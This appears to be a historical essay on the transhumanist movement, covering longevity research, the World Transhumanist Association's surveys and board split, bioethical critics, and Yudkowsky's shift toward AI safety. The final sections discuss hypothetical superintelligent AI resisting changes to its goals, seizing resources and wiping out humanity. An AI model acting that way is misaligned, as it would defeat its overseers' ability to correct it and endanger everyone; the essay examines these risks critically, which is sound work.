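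National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) describes the first test in a person, in April 2026, when an ophthalmologist in California injected a treatment called ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma. Sinclair, who had helped to invent the treatment, was watching. The trial is mainly about safety and is limited to particular diseases of the eye. If reprogramming turns out to reverse ageing more widely, it will be awkward for SENS, because de Grey left the kind of changes it resets off his list unless they caused cancer.

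Researchers are also trying to find out sooner whether a treatment extends life, because a trial that measures lifespan takes about three years in mice and is close to impossible in people. Afshar (2026), in *Scientists find ways to extend mice's lives*, reports on a study in which male mice received one of four life-extending drugs or a restricted diet. Within eight months, long before any difference in survival, small molecules in their tissues differed in recognisable ways from those in untreated mice. A similar test for people would be very useful, but nobody has shown that these signals carry over.

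### The missed dates

De Grey's mouse result was due in 2014 on his original schedule but had not arrived by late 2026. His defence is that he never got the $100 million a year on which the forecast depended. This is true, so the forecast has not strictly failed. But *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025) argues that SENS tends to attribute weak evidence for a treatment to a lack of money, when the theory or the technology might be at fault. The defence has also become less convincing as billions of dollars have gone into ageing research, some of it into treatments from his own list, with modest results so far.

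In 2006 he gave even odds that human treatments would arrive by about 2031, and in 2021 he gave even odds of reaching escape velocity by 2036. Life expectancy is rising far more slowly than this requires. In the United States, life expectancy at 65 rose by about two years between 2000 and 2024, or less than 0.1 of a year per year, while the worked example above starts at 0.2 and then speeds up for four decades. The demographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived countries have slowed since 1990. Nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at the age of 122. In 2022, Anders Sandberg told Gizmodo that "imminent life extension" was among the transhumanist ideas from the 1990s that had come to look quaint.

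The research has held up much better than the predicted dates. In 2013 Carlos López-Otín and four colleagues published "The Hallmarks of Aging", a list of nine processes behind ageing that became the field's standard framework. It overlaps heavily with de Grey's list of seven, and Linda Partridge, one of the five co-authors, had signed the statement against him. García-Barranquero and Pérez-González describe the remaining differences. A hallmark should occur in normal ageing, and ageing should speed up when an experiment makes the process worse and slow down when an experiment makes it better. Researchers who use the framework mostly want to add healthy years, and they don't regard ageing as a disease that medicine has a duty to abolish.

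It is hard to say how much of this transhumanists caused. Scientists had been studying senescent cells since the 1960s, and an experimental vaccine against amyloid had worked in mice in 1999. Myhrvold noted in 2006 that some of de Grey's claims paralleled existing research "while being more sensational". The campaign's main effect was probably to make the subject easier to talk about and to bring in donors such as Thiel before companies were interested. When the Extropy Institute closed in 2006, *Chapter's End*, on the life-extension activist site Fight Aging!, welcomed the closure as a sign that the cause was passing from futurists to scientists and patient advocates, who had no particular need for a transhumanist association.

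## The transhumanist associations, their opponents and their split, 1998–2012

The World Transhumanist Association grew quickly in the mid-2000s, though it never had much money. Slides from the World Transhumanist Association (2005) listed 3,000 members and 30 chapters. Its first executive director, James Hughes, resigned in November 2006. In his resignation letter, reprinted in the blog post *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), he counted about 3,800 active members in more than a hundred countries, twice as many as when he took the job in spring 2004. By 2007 the association had about 5,000 members.

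The association was weaker than these figures suggest. People could join without paying, but only those who paid dues could vote for the board or stand for it. It had one staff member, Marcelo Rinesi. Hughes worked without a salary while he held a paying job, produced a radio show and ran a second nonprofit. He said he had never found time for several things, including a new website, grant applications, leaflets and organising the volunteers. His successor, Giulio Prisco, wrote that the association was "severely limited by human and financial resources" and that some of its opponents were not. Two years later the association was looking for another executive director, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Job Opening* (2008) advertised the post as "currently voluntary".

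### The member surveys

The association surveyed its members in 2003, 2005 and 2007. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007) dates the first survey to 2004 and reports that more than 1,100 people answered the first two. Replying was voluntary, so the keenest members are probably over-represented. About 45% of the membership lived in the United States, as did roughly the same share of respondents.

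One aim of the survey was to find ten statements that people could use to check whether they were transhumanists. In 2005, 95% of respondents agreed that people have a right to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities. Most also thought it would be good if people could become many times more intelligent (92%) or live for hundreds of years or longer (80%), and 78% would consider uploading their minds if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person.

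Hughes proposed that anyone who agreed with half of the ten statements was probably a transhumanist. In the survey, 96% of transhumanists met this standard, but many other people would too. The statements cover abortion rights, openness to new technology, and the belief that progress comes from human effort and not from God, so a secular liberal with no wish to live to 300 could easily agree with half of them.

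About a quarter of the respondents were religious or spiritual in some sense. The best-organised of them founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in Utah in 2006. It became an affiliate of the world association, and its voting members could automatically vote there too.

Hughes also asked about politics. In Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list, he gave the results for more than twenty labels. Added up, they come to this:

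| Politics | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Left, from US-style liberals to communists | 35% | 38% |
| Libertarian, including European liberals | 23% | 22% |
| Conservative | 4% | 2% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| "Upwinger" or advocate of a future system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

By Hughes's own figures, the left outnumbered libertarians and conservatives by about 1.3 to one in the 2003 survey and 1.6 to one in the 2005 survey. He later summed up all three surveys as showing a ratio of two to one, which overstates the first two. In the 2006 message he had instead used the same numbers to show that left-wingers made up less than 40% of the association, because people on the list were calling it socialist. The left was the largest group in both years but not a majority. This was a big change from the Extropians' list, where most of those polled had chosen a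 libertarian or anarchist label.

Support for democracy was weaker than these labels suggest. In 2005 and 2007 the association asked whether multi-party democracies with civil liberties were the best existing political system. Hughes (2010) reported with some alarm in *Problems of Transhumanism* that a third of respondents did not say yes.

The results of the 2007 survey came out in January 2008. Reynolds (2008) highlighted the most striking ones in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a post for a group critical of human genetic engineering. Ninety percent of the respondents were men, and almost a third expected emerging technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds concluded that the respondents who expected this were happy to promote technologies they thought would do great harm.

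That is probably a misreading, since many respondents likely took the question to be about the Singularity. In 2013 Hughes put nearly the same statement, with the date changed to 2050, to readers of a website he ran. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes 2013) reports that 52% of those who supported singularitarianism agreed with it, against 31% of the rest. But it is harder to explain away Reynolds's finding that only 46% of the members surveyed in 2007 believed humans and posthumans could live together in one society.

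### Kass's council and *Beyond Therapy*

By then transhumanists had serious opponents, some of whom advised the American government. In 2001 President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics and made Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher at the University of Chicago, its chairman. Its report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) dealt with uses of biotechnology that go further than healing the sick, including choosing children's traits, improving athletes, slowing ageing and changing moods with drugs.

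The council took seriously the familiar worries that new treatments might be unsafe, that the rich might get them first, and that people might feel forced to use them to keep up. But its members were most troubled by four objections that would apply even to a safe, cheap and voluntary enhancement. People who remake themselves at will lose respect for what nature has given them. A runner who wins because of a drug is less responsible for the win. Someone who changes enough may no longer be the same person. And people may settle for shallow substitutes, such as contentment from a pill when they have nothing to be content about.

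The council suggested that people commit themselves to work, marriage and children partly because they know their time is short. It added that a society whose members hardly aged might renew itself less, because the old would keep the best positions and the young would wait decades for them. The council did not call for a ban on research on ageing.

Nick Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Toby Ord gave the best transhumanist answer in 2006, with what they called the reversal test. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quality, such as intelligence or lifespan, whether it would be good to reduce it. Someone who says no believes that the present level is about the best possible, and needs to explain why. If they can't, their view probably comes from a bias in favour of whatever exists.

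The test works quite well against the argument about commitment, since few people who fear a lifespan of 150 years think that everyone would live more seriously if they died at 40. But it doesn't prove that longer lives are better, and Bostrom and Ord accepted that there can be good reasons to leave a trait as it is. Evolution may have balanced the trait against its costs, or the change itself may do damage. The test also doesn't resolve the problem of professors keeping their jobs for two centuries. Transhumanists saw that as a practical problem that societies could solve with new rules about jobs and pensions, which is plausible but untried.

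### Fukuyama, Habermas and Sandel

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked several thinkers to name the world's most dangerous idea. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who sat on Kass's council, chose transhumanism. His main argument was that it threatens equality. People differ greatly in beauty, strength and intelligence, but Fukuyama held that they can claim equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than these differences. He argued that people who changed that essence in themselves might claim greater rights, and that those who couldn't afford the same changes could no longer object by appealing to a shared essence.

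He added that human traits are linked, violence to the ability to defend oneself and jealousy to love, so engineering away a vice might also remove a virtue.

Bostrom replied the same year. He denied that equal rights depend on a single human essence, or that enhancement would destroy one if it existed. He argued that societies had extended rights to groups they once excluded, and could do so again for posthumans and artificial minds. Hughes made a related argument in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), that rights belong to persons, meaning self-aware beings of any kind.

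This is a good answer to the question of who ought to have rights, but a weaker one to Fukuyama's prediction about how enhanced people would behave. Powerful people can ignore a theory that gives everyone equal rights, and more than half of the association's members had not affirmed that the two groups could share a society. Fukuyama's package argument is a reason to test changes carefully and one at a time. It would justify a general ban only if nobody could find out which traits go together.

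The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a narrower objection. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, he objected to parents choosing their children's genes for any purpose except preventing disease. He argued that children can question and eventually reject the way they were raised, but can't do the same with genes chosen for them. Habermas thought that people designed by someone else might be unable to see their lives as their own. They would also never be on equal terms with their designers, because they could neither undo the decision made about them nor make a similar one in return. He accepted treatment for serious disease because parents could safely assume that the child would have agreed to it.

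The usual reply is that nobody chooses their own genes, and that leaving them to chance is no kinder than letting a parent choose. Bostrom, answering a similar argument by the philosopher Hans Jonas, added that better health, more talents and more self-control open more paths in life than they close. That seems right about a general ability such as memory. But Habermas was worried about the relationship between two people when one has plans for the other, and genes left to chance create no such relationship. His objection is stronger when parents choose something specific, such as a gift for the violin, than when they choose something that would help with almost any plan. It also doesn't apply to most of what transhumanists wanted, which was for adults to alter themselves.

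Michael Sandel, a Harvard philosopher and another member of Kass's council, published "The Case Against Perfection" in *The Atlantic* in 2004. His main objection to enhancement was the wish for mastery behind it. Parents who regard a child's abilities as a gift learn to accept what they didn't choose, but they might not if they could order those abilities. Sandel also expected parents to be held responsible for every trait they had failed to select. And he expected people to care less about each other. Healthy people share the costs of illness with the sick partly because they know their own good health is luck, and they would have less reason to share if they came to see it as an achievement.

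Bostrom replied that some of nature's gifts are poisoned. Cancer, malaria and dementia are as natural as musical talent, and nobody thinks doctors lack humility for treating them. Sandel agreed that disease should be treated, so his argument needs a clear line between healing and enhancing, and a treatment for ageing would do both. The reversal test doesn't help much against him, because he objected to the attitude of the people choosing enhancements and had no view about the ideal level of intelligence.

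His point about solidarity is a prediction about insurance and taxes, and it doesn't depend on any of this. The technoprogressives, left-leaning transhumanists who wanted enhancements regulated for safety and shared equally, took the prediction seriously enough to propose that public health systems provide enhancements.

This opposition did the movement some good. Bush's restrictions on stem-cell research and Kass's council pushed academic bioethicists such as John Harris and Julian Savulescu in Britain and Arthur Caplan in the United States to defend enhancement openly. Hughes boasted in his 2006 letter that newspapers now used the word "transhumanist" without explaining it.

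### The proactionary principle

The Extropy Institute responded to *Beyond Therapy* with an online conference in February 2004, the Vital Progress Summit, where Max More set out an alternative to the precautionary principle. Under one well-known version of that principle, from 1998, people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and those who want to go ahead have to show that the activity is safe.

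More thought this rule counted the harm that a technology might do and ignored the harm of going without it. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, there would have been no chlorinated water, no electricity and no X-rays. In a version from 2005, his "proactionary principle" had ten clauses:

1. **Freedom to innovate.** This freedom is valuable to humanity, so anyone who proposes a restriction has to justify it.
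2. **Objectivity.** Decision-makers should rely on science and explicit forecasting methods, with disinterested experts and someone assigned to argue the other side.
3. **Comprehensiveness.** They should compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count the benefits lost by giving up a technology.
4. **Openness.** Everyone whom the decision affects should be able to contribute.
5. **Simplicity.** Methods should be no more complicated than the problem requires.
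6. **Triage.** Known threats to health and the environment come before hypothetical ones.
7. **Symmetrical treatment.** A risk from technology deserves the same weight as an equal risk from nature.
8. **Proportionality.** Restrictions are worth considering only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and they should be no larger than that harm warrants.
9. **Prioritisation.** Risks to people and other intelligent beings come before risks to other species, threats to health before purely environmental ones, and immediate threats before distant ones. More certain threats and irreversible effects also get priority.
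10. **Renewal.** Each decision should include a date for looking at it again.

At least half of this is ordinary cost–benefit analysis, which many regulators would accept without calling themselves proactionary. Clauses 3 and 7 correct a real fault, which is that safety agencies have a motive to delay. An agency gets blamed when a drug it approved kills people, but it gets hardly any blame when a drug it delayed would have saved them.

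The main objection concerns harms that are improbable but enormous. If a technology had one chance in a thousand of killing everyone, the expected loss for the 2005 population of about 6.5 billion would be 6.5 million lives, before counting future generations. A simple cost–benefit calculation would justify a great deal of caution. Clause 8 might rule out that caution, because one in a thousand may not count as a significant probability, and More gave no figure. Clauses 6 and 9 also weaken the case for caution by putting known and immediate threats first. Clause 9 does give priority to irreversible effects, which favours caution, but this helps only in choosing between measures once someone has justified acting at all.

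The burden of proof in clause 1 makes this worse for anything really new. Evidence that a technology is dangerous often comes from accidents. With a drug or a type of aircraft, people can learn from an accident and change the rules, and over the long run this has worked well. It doesn't work if the first accident leaves nobody to learn from it. The principle therefore suits most technologies, but not the self-copying machines and superhuman intelligences that transhumanists talked about most.

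### The Extropy Institute closes

The proactionary principle only briefly outlived the Extropy Institute, which had produced it. In 2006 the Institute's board voted unanimously to close it. Natasha Vita-More, its president, told members that the board considered the Institute's mission "essentially completed", because it had developed a philosophy of transhumanism, encouraged debate about it and brought it to the public. The Institute planned to turn its website into a library and then to set up a network promoting the principle.

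The claim that the Institute had completed its mission is partly true. Its ideas had spread well beyond its members, and a larger association was carrying them on, with More and Vita-More as honorary vice-chairs. But an organization that closes because it has completed its mission has not usually been quiet for the previous five years. The letter lists five Extro conferences, the last in 2001, and the magazine had stopped printing in the 1990s. Hughes, who was not neutral, later wrote that the Extropians had dwindled and ended up inside the rival body. Fight Aging! described the closure as a handover to scientists and patient advocates.

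These readings fit together fairly well. An organisation that introduces strange ideas to the public has less to do once the public is familiar with them, and its members leave for groups with more specific work. The proposed network never achieved much, which suggests that the board lacked people and energy as well as tasks.

### Technoprogressives and the name Humanity+

The second nonprofit that had been taking up Hughes's time was the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which he and Bostrom founded in 2005. Hughes wanted it to be a technoprogressive think tank that would work on policy while the association campaigned. He had first called these politics "democratic transhumanism". Technoprogressives and libertarians quarrelled over whether governments should pay for research, regulate enhancements for safety and provide them through universal health care.

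The technoprogressives also disagreed with the Singularitarians about how fast AI would advance. Hughes thought a sudden jump to superintelligence was unlikely and change would be gradual, leaving time for democratic control. Yudkowsky thought the first superhuman AI would decide nearly everything. If so, persuading voters was a poor use of effort, and he wrote that raising $100 million would be far easier than changing politics across the world. Two weeks after leaving the association's board in 2010, Hughes attacked this view in *Problems of Transhumanism*. He compared rule by a benevolent AI, which would know what people wanted better than they did, to Marxist-Leninist ideas about the Party.

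The number of technoprogressives is hard to estimate. In the association's 2007 survey, 16% of members used the word for themselves. In a 2013 IEET survey with more than 400 replies, 48% did, but the respondents were readers of a technoprogressive website. A hostile blogger argued in Amor Mundi's *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009) that only a "vanishingly small minority" of transhumanists supported a basic income and that many would denounce it as socialism. The surveys covered labels, not support for a basic income, so the blogger could be right about that policy even though at least a third of the members called themselves left-wing.

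Meanwhile the association was changing its name to Humanity+. It still used the old name for its January 2008 election. By that December its notices used "Humanity+ (WTA)", and it had started a magazine, *H+*. The 2009 date that some sources give for the change seems to be the year it dropped the old name.

The new name went with a milder tone, and at the start of 2009 at least one outsider believed that the moderates had won. Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009) described an "unthreatening organization" that gave a lot of attention to policy and government. The writer, who preferred "suitably outrageous extremes", complained that the new draft of the Transhumanist Declaration had far more about these subjects than about progress.

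### The 2009 election

Hughes gave a very different account a few years later. He wrote that in 2009 libertarians and Singularitarians had campaigned to take over the board and pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman. Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, ran a project to build self-governing cities at sea. According to Hughes, the philanthropy of Peter Thiel, who funded that project and the Singularity Institute, then helped the libertarians and Singularitarians dominate the movement.

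The details of the election don't fit this very well. Under the rules in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008), the five candidates with the most votes got two-year terms and the runners-up got one-year terms. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) named the winners. Sonia Arrison, George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Todd Huffman and Mike LaTorra got two-year terms, and Friedman, Jonas Lamis and Mike Treder got one-year terms.

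Friedman was therefore not among the five most popular candidates. Arrison worked for a free-market think tank, which supports Hughes's story. But half of the winners, Dvorsky, Goertzel, LaTorra and Treder, were people the IEET counted as its own. Goertzel also belonged to the other camp, as the Singularity Institute's director of research, so the two sides overlapped. Hughes and Bostrom stayed on the board for another year.

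The real break came in January 2010, when IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were leaving the Humanity+ board, while Goertzel and LaTorra would stay and Goertzel would become chair. The announcement contained no complaint about a takeover. One reader welcomed the change in a comment, calling it a formal "divorce" and hoping that Humanity+ would return to "radical and visionary futurism". Cannon (2010), in *MTA Affiliation and Unaffiliation with Humanity+*, wrote that Bostrom and Hughes "chose not to continue" as directors. Treder's one-year term was ending, but Dvorsky had a year left.

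Nobody from the winning side seems to have answered Hughes directly. The closest thing to their account is the next candidates' statements about themselves in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010). Michael Vassar, president of the Singularity Institute, ran on having brought more people into the movement and on a New York conference that he called the movement's largest so far. The entrepreneur David Orban wanted more members and more use of social media. Vita-More wanted more attention to art and storytelling, and described her politics as "a focus on problem-solving". None of them proposed a libertarian policy. They seem to have wanted a bigger and livelier organisation, and to have thought that arguments about health care got in the way.

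Hughes was right that power shifted away from his allies, but the left seems mostly to have quit, after years of board quarrels that Hughes had called "tumultuous" in 2006. They may have quit because they expected to lose, in which case his version differs little from the milder one. His claim about Thiel is the weakest part of his account. Thiel did fund organisations that Friedman and Vassar ran, but Hughes gave no example of Thiel's money going into the election or Humanity+, and a few hundred dollars would have paid for many votes.

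In April 2010 Humanity+ ended its affiliation programme. This cut its formal ties with the IEET, as expected after the split, but also with the Singularity Institute, which a Singularitarian takeover doesn't explain. Cannon, who belonged to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, suspected that the new directors found the Mormons embarrassing and dropped all seven affiliates to avoid looking anti-religious. The directors had recently worried about publicly acknowledging a Mormon contribution to one of their projects. Cannon had an obvious interest in the matter, but his explanation fits the facts at least as well as Hughes's.

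### Humanity+ after the split

The new leadership organised conferences, including one at Harvard in June 2010 and one in San Francisco in December 2012. The IEET continued to publish its journal and policy articles. In 2014 a group of technoprogressives met in Paris and issued their own declaration. The French transhumanist association has used the name Technoprog.

In late 2026 Humanity+ is a small educational nonprofit with Vita-More as its executive director. It still promotes the ethical use of technology to extend human abilities and still elects directors. Humanity+'s *Elections 2023* (2023) introduced the candidates for two board seats. One of them, Wei Sun, had founded the organization's Chinese chapter in 2013. After ten years the chapter had nearly 200 people in its chat group, and its 2018 conference in Beijing had drawn about 200 people a day.

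Two of the other candidates had platforms that would have fit the 2009 election. Edward Hudgins, who had worked for free-market think tanks, wanted to remove the government barriers that hold back innovators. Didier Coeurnelle, a Belgian jurist and vice-president of Technoprog, wanted longer lives for everyone and more work on existential risks, especially those from AI. Coeurnelle was already on the board but had to stand again because, by his account, four of its members had recently decided that he and one other member should step down.

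## How the Singularity Institute turned from speed to safety, 2000–2010

By 2009, when the Singularitarians were supposedly taking over Humanity+, the Singularity Institute had given up its original aim of creating a superhuman AI as fast as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, had come to believe that an AI built that way would kill everyone.

Nearly all the evidence for how this happened comes from Yudkowsky. Some is in papers and messages he wrote at the time, and the rest is in a series of blog posts from autumn 2008, in which he criticized his younger self, often in the third person. The posts are candid, but he meant them as lessons in how to think, so he may have made the story neater than it was. He also admitted in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he could hardly stand to read his old work and wasn't sure in what order things had happened.

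### A distrust of caution

In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that he grew up seeing history as a fight between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and steam engines. When someone told him that technology has risks as well as benefits, he assumed they wanted either easy applause or a way to regulate technology out of existence. His father used to say that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out* by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, a reply to predictions that the Earth was about to run out of resources.

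In 2008 he still thought this had some merit. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful medicines, and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. But he now thought he had been wrong to believe that avoiding everything over-cautious people did was enough to make him right. That belief had also made slowing down at all feel like joining people he despised.

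Yudkowsky's belief that intelligence brings morality also went back to his childhood. According to *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), his parents had told him that experience mattered more than intelligence, for example when he questioned Judaism. He concluded that people who played down intelligence didn't understand it. Later, someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, since being clever has nothing to do with being good. He dismissed the question because he thought it was another attempt to play down intelligence.

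### The nanotechnology debate of 1997–98

Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for technology first weakened in about 1997 or 1998, during an argument over whether people could defend themselves against weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Some of his fellow technophiles thought defence would be easy, and a few talked of unbreakable walls of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had held the advantage over defenders since 1945. He added that people couldn't even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every one and zero.

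By the end of the debate he had realized that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. Until then he had thought that only individual lives were at stake. He asked himself how he had missed something so obvious, and decided that he had been too attached to the benefits he expected.

But he still planned to build AI at full speed, now in order to get there before nanotechnology. His writings from the time show the new motive, since the war he feared is his main reason for haste in the Plan of 1999 but not in "Staring into the Singularity" three years earlier. As he acknowledged in 2008, people ought to be suspicious when a new danger leads them to do exactly what they were already doing.

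### An argument from the meaning of life

Yudkowsky had also tried to prove that creating a superintelligence was the right thing to do. He reconstructed the 1997 argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning. The expected gain from building a superintelligence is then

*pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*

where *M* is the gain if life has a meaning and *N* is the gain if it has none. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, no outcome is better than any other, so *N* is zero and drops out. That leaves *M*. People have argued about the meaning of life for thousands of years without settling it, so a superintelligence has a better chance of finding the answer. Therefore *M* is positive, and we should build one.

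Both halves fail. *M* is positive only if the machine would act on the answer once it found it, which Yudkowsky took for granted. He assumed that whatever could compel any possible mind to act was what people mean by "right".

He began to doubt the other half in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even if life had no meaning. If their preference counts, *N* is no longer zero, and it could be very negative. His first answer was that if nothing is right, it can't be right to respect anyone's preferences either. But he recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) that he then thought of Brian Atkins, the co-founder who was paying for the institute. Atkins would probably prefer not to die, whether or not life had meaning. Yudkowsky felt that Atkins, who was helping out of altruism, shouldn't come to regret it. So he started to work out how programmers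 could give an AI a fallback morality, in case it didn't find one by pure logic.

By his own account, he began the safety programme to fix what he saw as a tiny flaw in an otherwise perfect argument. He later thought his reasons hardly mattered, because the work forced him to think about morality as something a programmer has to specify.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky (2001) set out the result in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He defined Friendly AI as AI whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, however far it goes beyond the human level. He ruled out any method that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a method would fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could confine the AI by force.

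He wanted programmers to give the AI a purpose and let it work out how to act, rather than give it a list of commandments. As an example, he described a planet where political parties fight over whether to drive on the left or the right. Both sides ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller should aim for fewer accidents and find out whether driving on the left or the right is safer.

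But the programmers might get the purpose wrong. Yudkowsky's main answer was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats the description of its goal as a hypothesis about something outside itself, such as what the programmers really meant. Such an AI can treat a correction as useful evidence, whereas an AI that regards its current goal as final has a reason to resist changes to it, because they would make that goal less likely to be achieved. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley developed a similar idea mathematically in the 2010s. The weak point of this approach is that the programmers still have to specify the right outside thing for the AI to aim at.

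He also considered an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it. He argued that everyone who hears this story knows the behaviour is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might avoid it without compromises in its design. This came close to his old mistake, because an AI could understand the judgement perfectly and not care about it.

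Ben Goertzel, then at Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Eric Drexler also praised it.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky remembered Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that his earlier theory was wrong. He sounded more worried in the 2001 paper, where he wrote that what was at stake was "simply, the future of humanity". Yet only two months before that paper, he had thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be highly ethical. These statements are consistent if he thought a disaster was unlikely but would be enormous if it came.

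He no longer assumed that AI was the one technology that couldn't be dangerous, but he was still in a hurry and meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money. The paper's table of contents marks policies with a plus or minus sign, and regulation and relinquishment both have minuses.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized the Singularity Institute in *SIAI critique* (2003). He thought Yudkowsky ignored the political process, and he quoted a passage in *Creating Friendly AI* about what would happen if someone tried to get Congress to regulate AI. Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day. Hibbard argued that banning AI was technically impossible and leaving it unregulated was politically impossible, so regulation was the only option. Governments have since slowly begun to regulate AI, so his forecast looks better now than it did in 2003.

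Hibbard's technical proposal did worse. He wanted to build machines that valued human happiness and learned to recognise it from signs such as smiles. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence trained this way might cover the solar system with microscopic smiling faces, and that its makers' frowns would then be too few to outweigh them.

### Late 2002

According to Yudkowsky, the real break came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. In the plot, a mindless physical effect forced a certain outcome by arranging the past to produce it. He had already been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and the effect was a third thing that steered events towards particular results. He came to see all three as what he called optimisation processes, which limit the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes.

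This let him think about an AI without imagining a person inside it. When he pictured someone with goals, it seemed natural to ask whether they would be wise enough to choose good ones. That question made no sense for a process that just steers the future, because it would steer toward whatever target it was given.

He then reexamined his 1997 design. He concluded that, to the extent it was coherent enough to do anything, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. This was presumably because it was meant to search for a purpose, and a machine without one would collect whatever is useful for any purpose.

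In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he realised in late 2002 that he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready to write code. This was hard because people in the field respected those who had a program or were about to start one. He also rejected his earlier argument that if he slowed down to work on safety, a more careless project would build AI first. He reasoned that even the best available project could still kill everyone, and that having good reasons to take a risk doesn't reduce it.

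The exact date is uncertain. The index to the series, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby), puts the final break in 2003, and MIRI dates its change of focus to about the same year. Other accounts give 2005, when the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley. The documents show only that Yudkowsky himself had changed his mind by 29 December 2004, when he referred in a message to the mailing list SL4 to having been mistaken earlier in life about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences (Yudkowsky 2004). The cancellation of Flare in 2003 fits his memory of a halt. Most likely he changed his mind in 2002 or 2003 and the organisation followed over the next two years.

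### Why intelligence does not ensure goodness

Suppose that a machine chooses among actions by predicting their results. For each action *a* it calculates

∑ *P*(*o*|*a*) *U*(*o*)

and takes the action with the highest total. *P*(*o*|*a*) is the probability that the action leads to outcome *o*, and *U*(*o*) is a number for how strongly the machine favours that outcome. The machine becomes more intelligent as its predictions get more accurate and it gets better at finding good actions. Neither improvement alters *U*. If you replaced *U* with −*U*, the machine would be exactly as clever and would work just as hard for the opposite result.

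People later called this the orthogonality thesis. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends the thesis and compares it to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. The thesis has convinced even some people who doubt that AI is a great danger. When Yudkowsky put his case to the economist Bryan Caplan as a list of statements, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

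The claim that a careless design could kill everyone depends on two further assumptions. The first is that almost any goal would give a machine a reason to gather matter and energy. In Yudkowsky's standard example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could use the atoms in people's bodies, even without any hostility toward them. The second is that the machine would become powerful enough to take the resources it could use. That depends on how an intelligence explosion would go, which nobody had shown.

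Yudkowsky's earlier belief fails here. A superintelligence might predict better than any philosopher what people would call right after long reflection, but that knowledge is part of *P*, and it affects the machine's behaviour only if *U* gives the machine a reason to act on it.

Some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. If they are right, a machine that had no such motivation wouldn't really be making moral judgements, but it could still take the planet apart, so their view doesn't make us any safer.

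The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a more practical objection. If intelligence and goals were unconnected, he argued, we couldn't expect education and knowledge to make people better. The two are probably connected in people, and might be to some degree in a machine, depending on how people build it. The formula specifies the goal separately, whereas modern AI systems learn their skills and something like goals together, largely from human writing. That may make decent goals more likely in these systems than in a machine designed from scratch.

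So the argument refutes the belief that a superintelligence must be good, but it doesn't show that one will probably be bad. To support that second claim, Yudkowsky relied on examples such as the smiling faces, in which a sensible-looking target leads to a terrible result. These examples show how a programmer could fail, but he had no way to measure how often that would happen.

### The plan to build it first

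The institute still planned to build the first superhuman AI itself. By 2004 Yudkowsky had divided the work into three problems. One was to keep an AI's goal stable while it rewrote itself. He thought this was fairly straightforward in theory, though his colleagues were still publishing papers on it ten years later. Another was to choose something nice for the AI to do. The hardest was to find a way of stating the goal that wouldn't automatically lead the AI to wipe out humanity. He proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which the AI would do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

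In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky still hoped for a Friendly AI that came from deep insight into how intelligence works. In a 2011 video, he described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one, and summed up his reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

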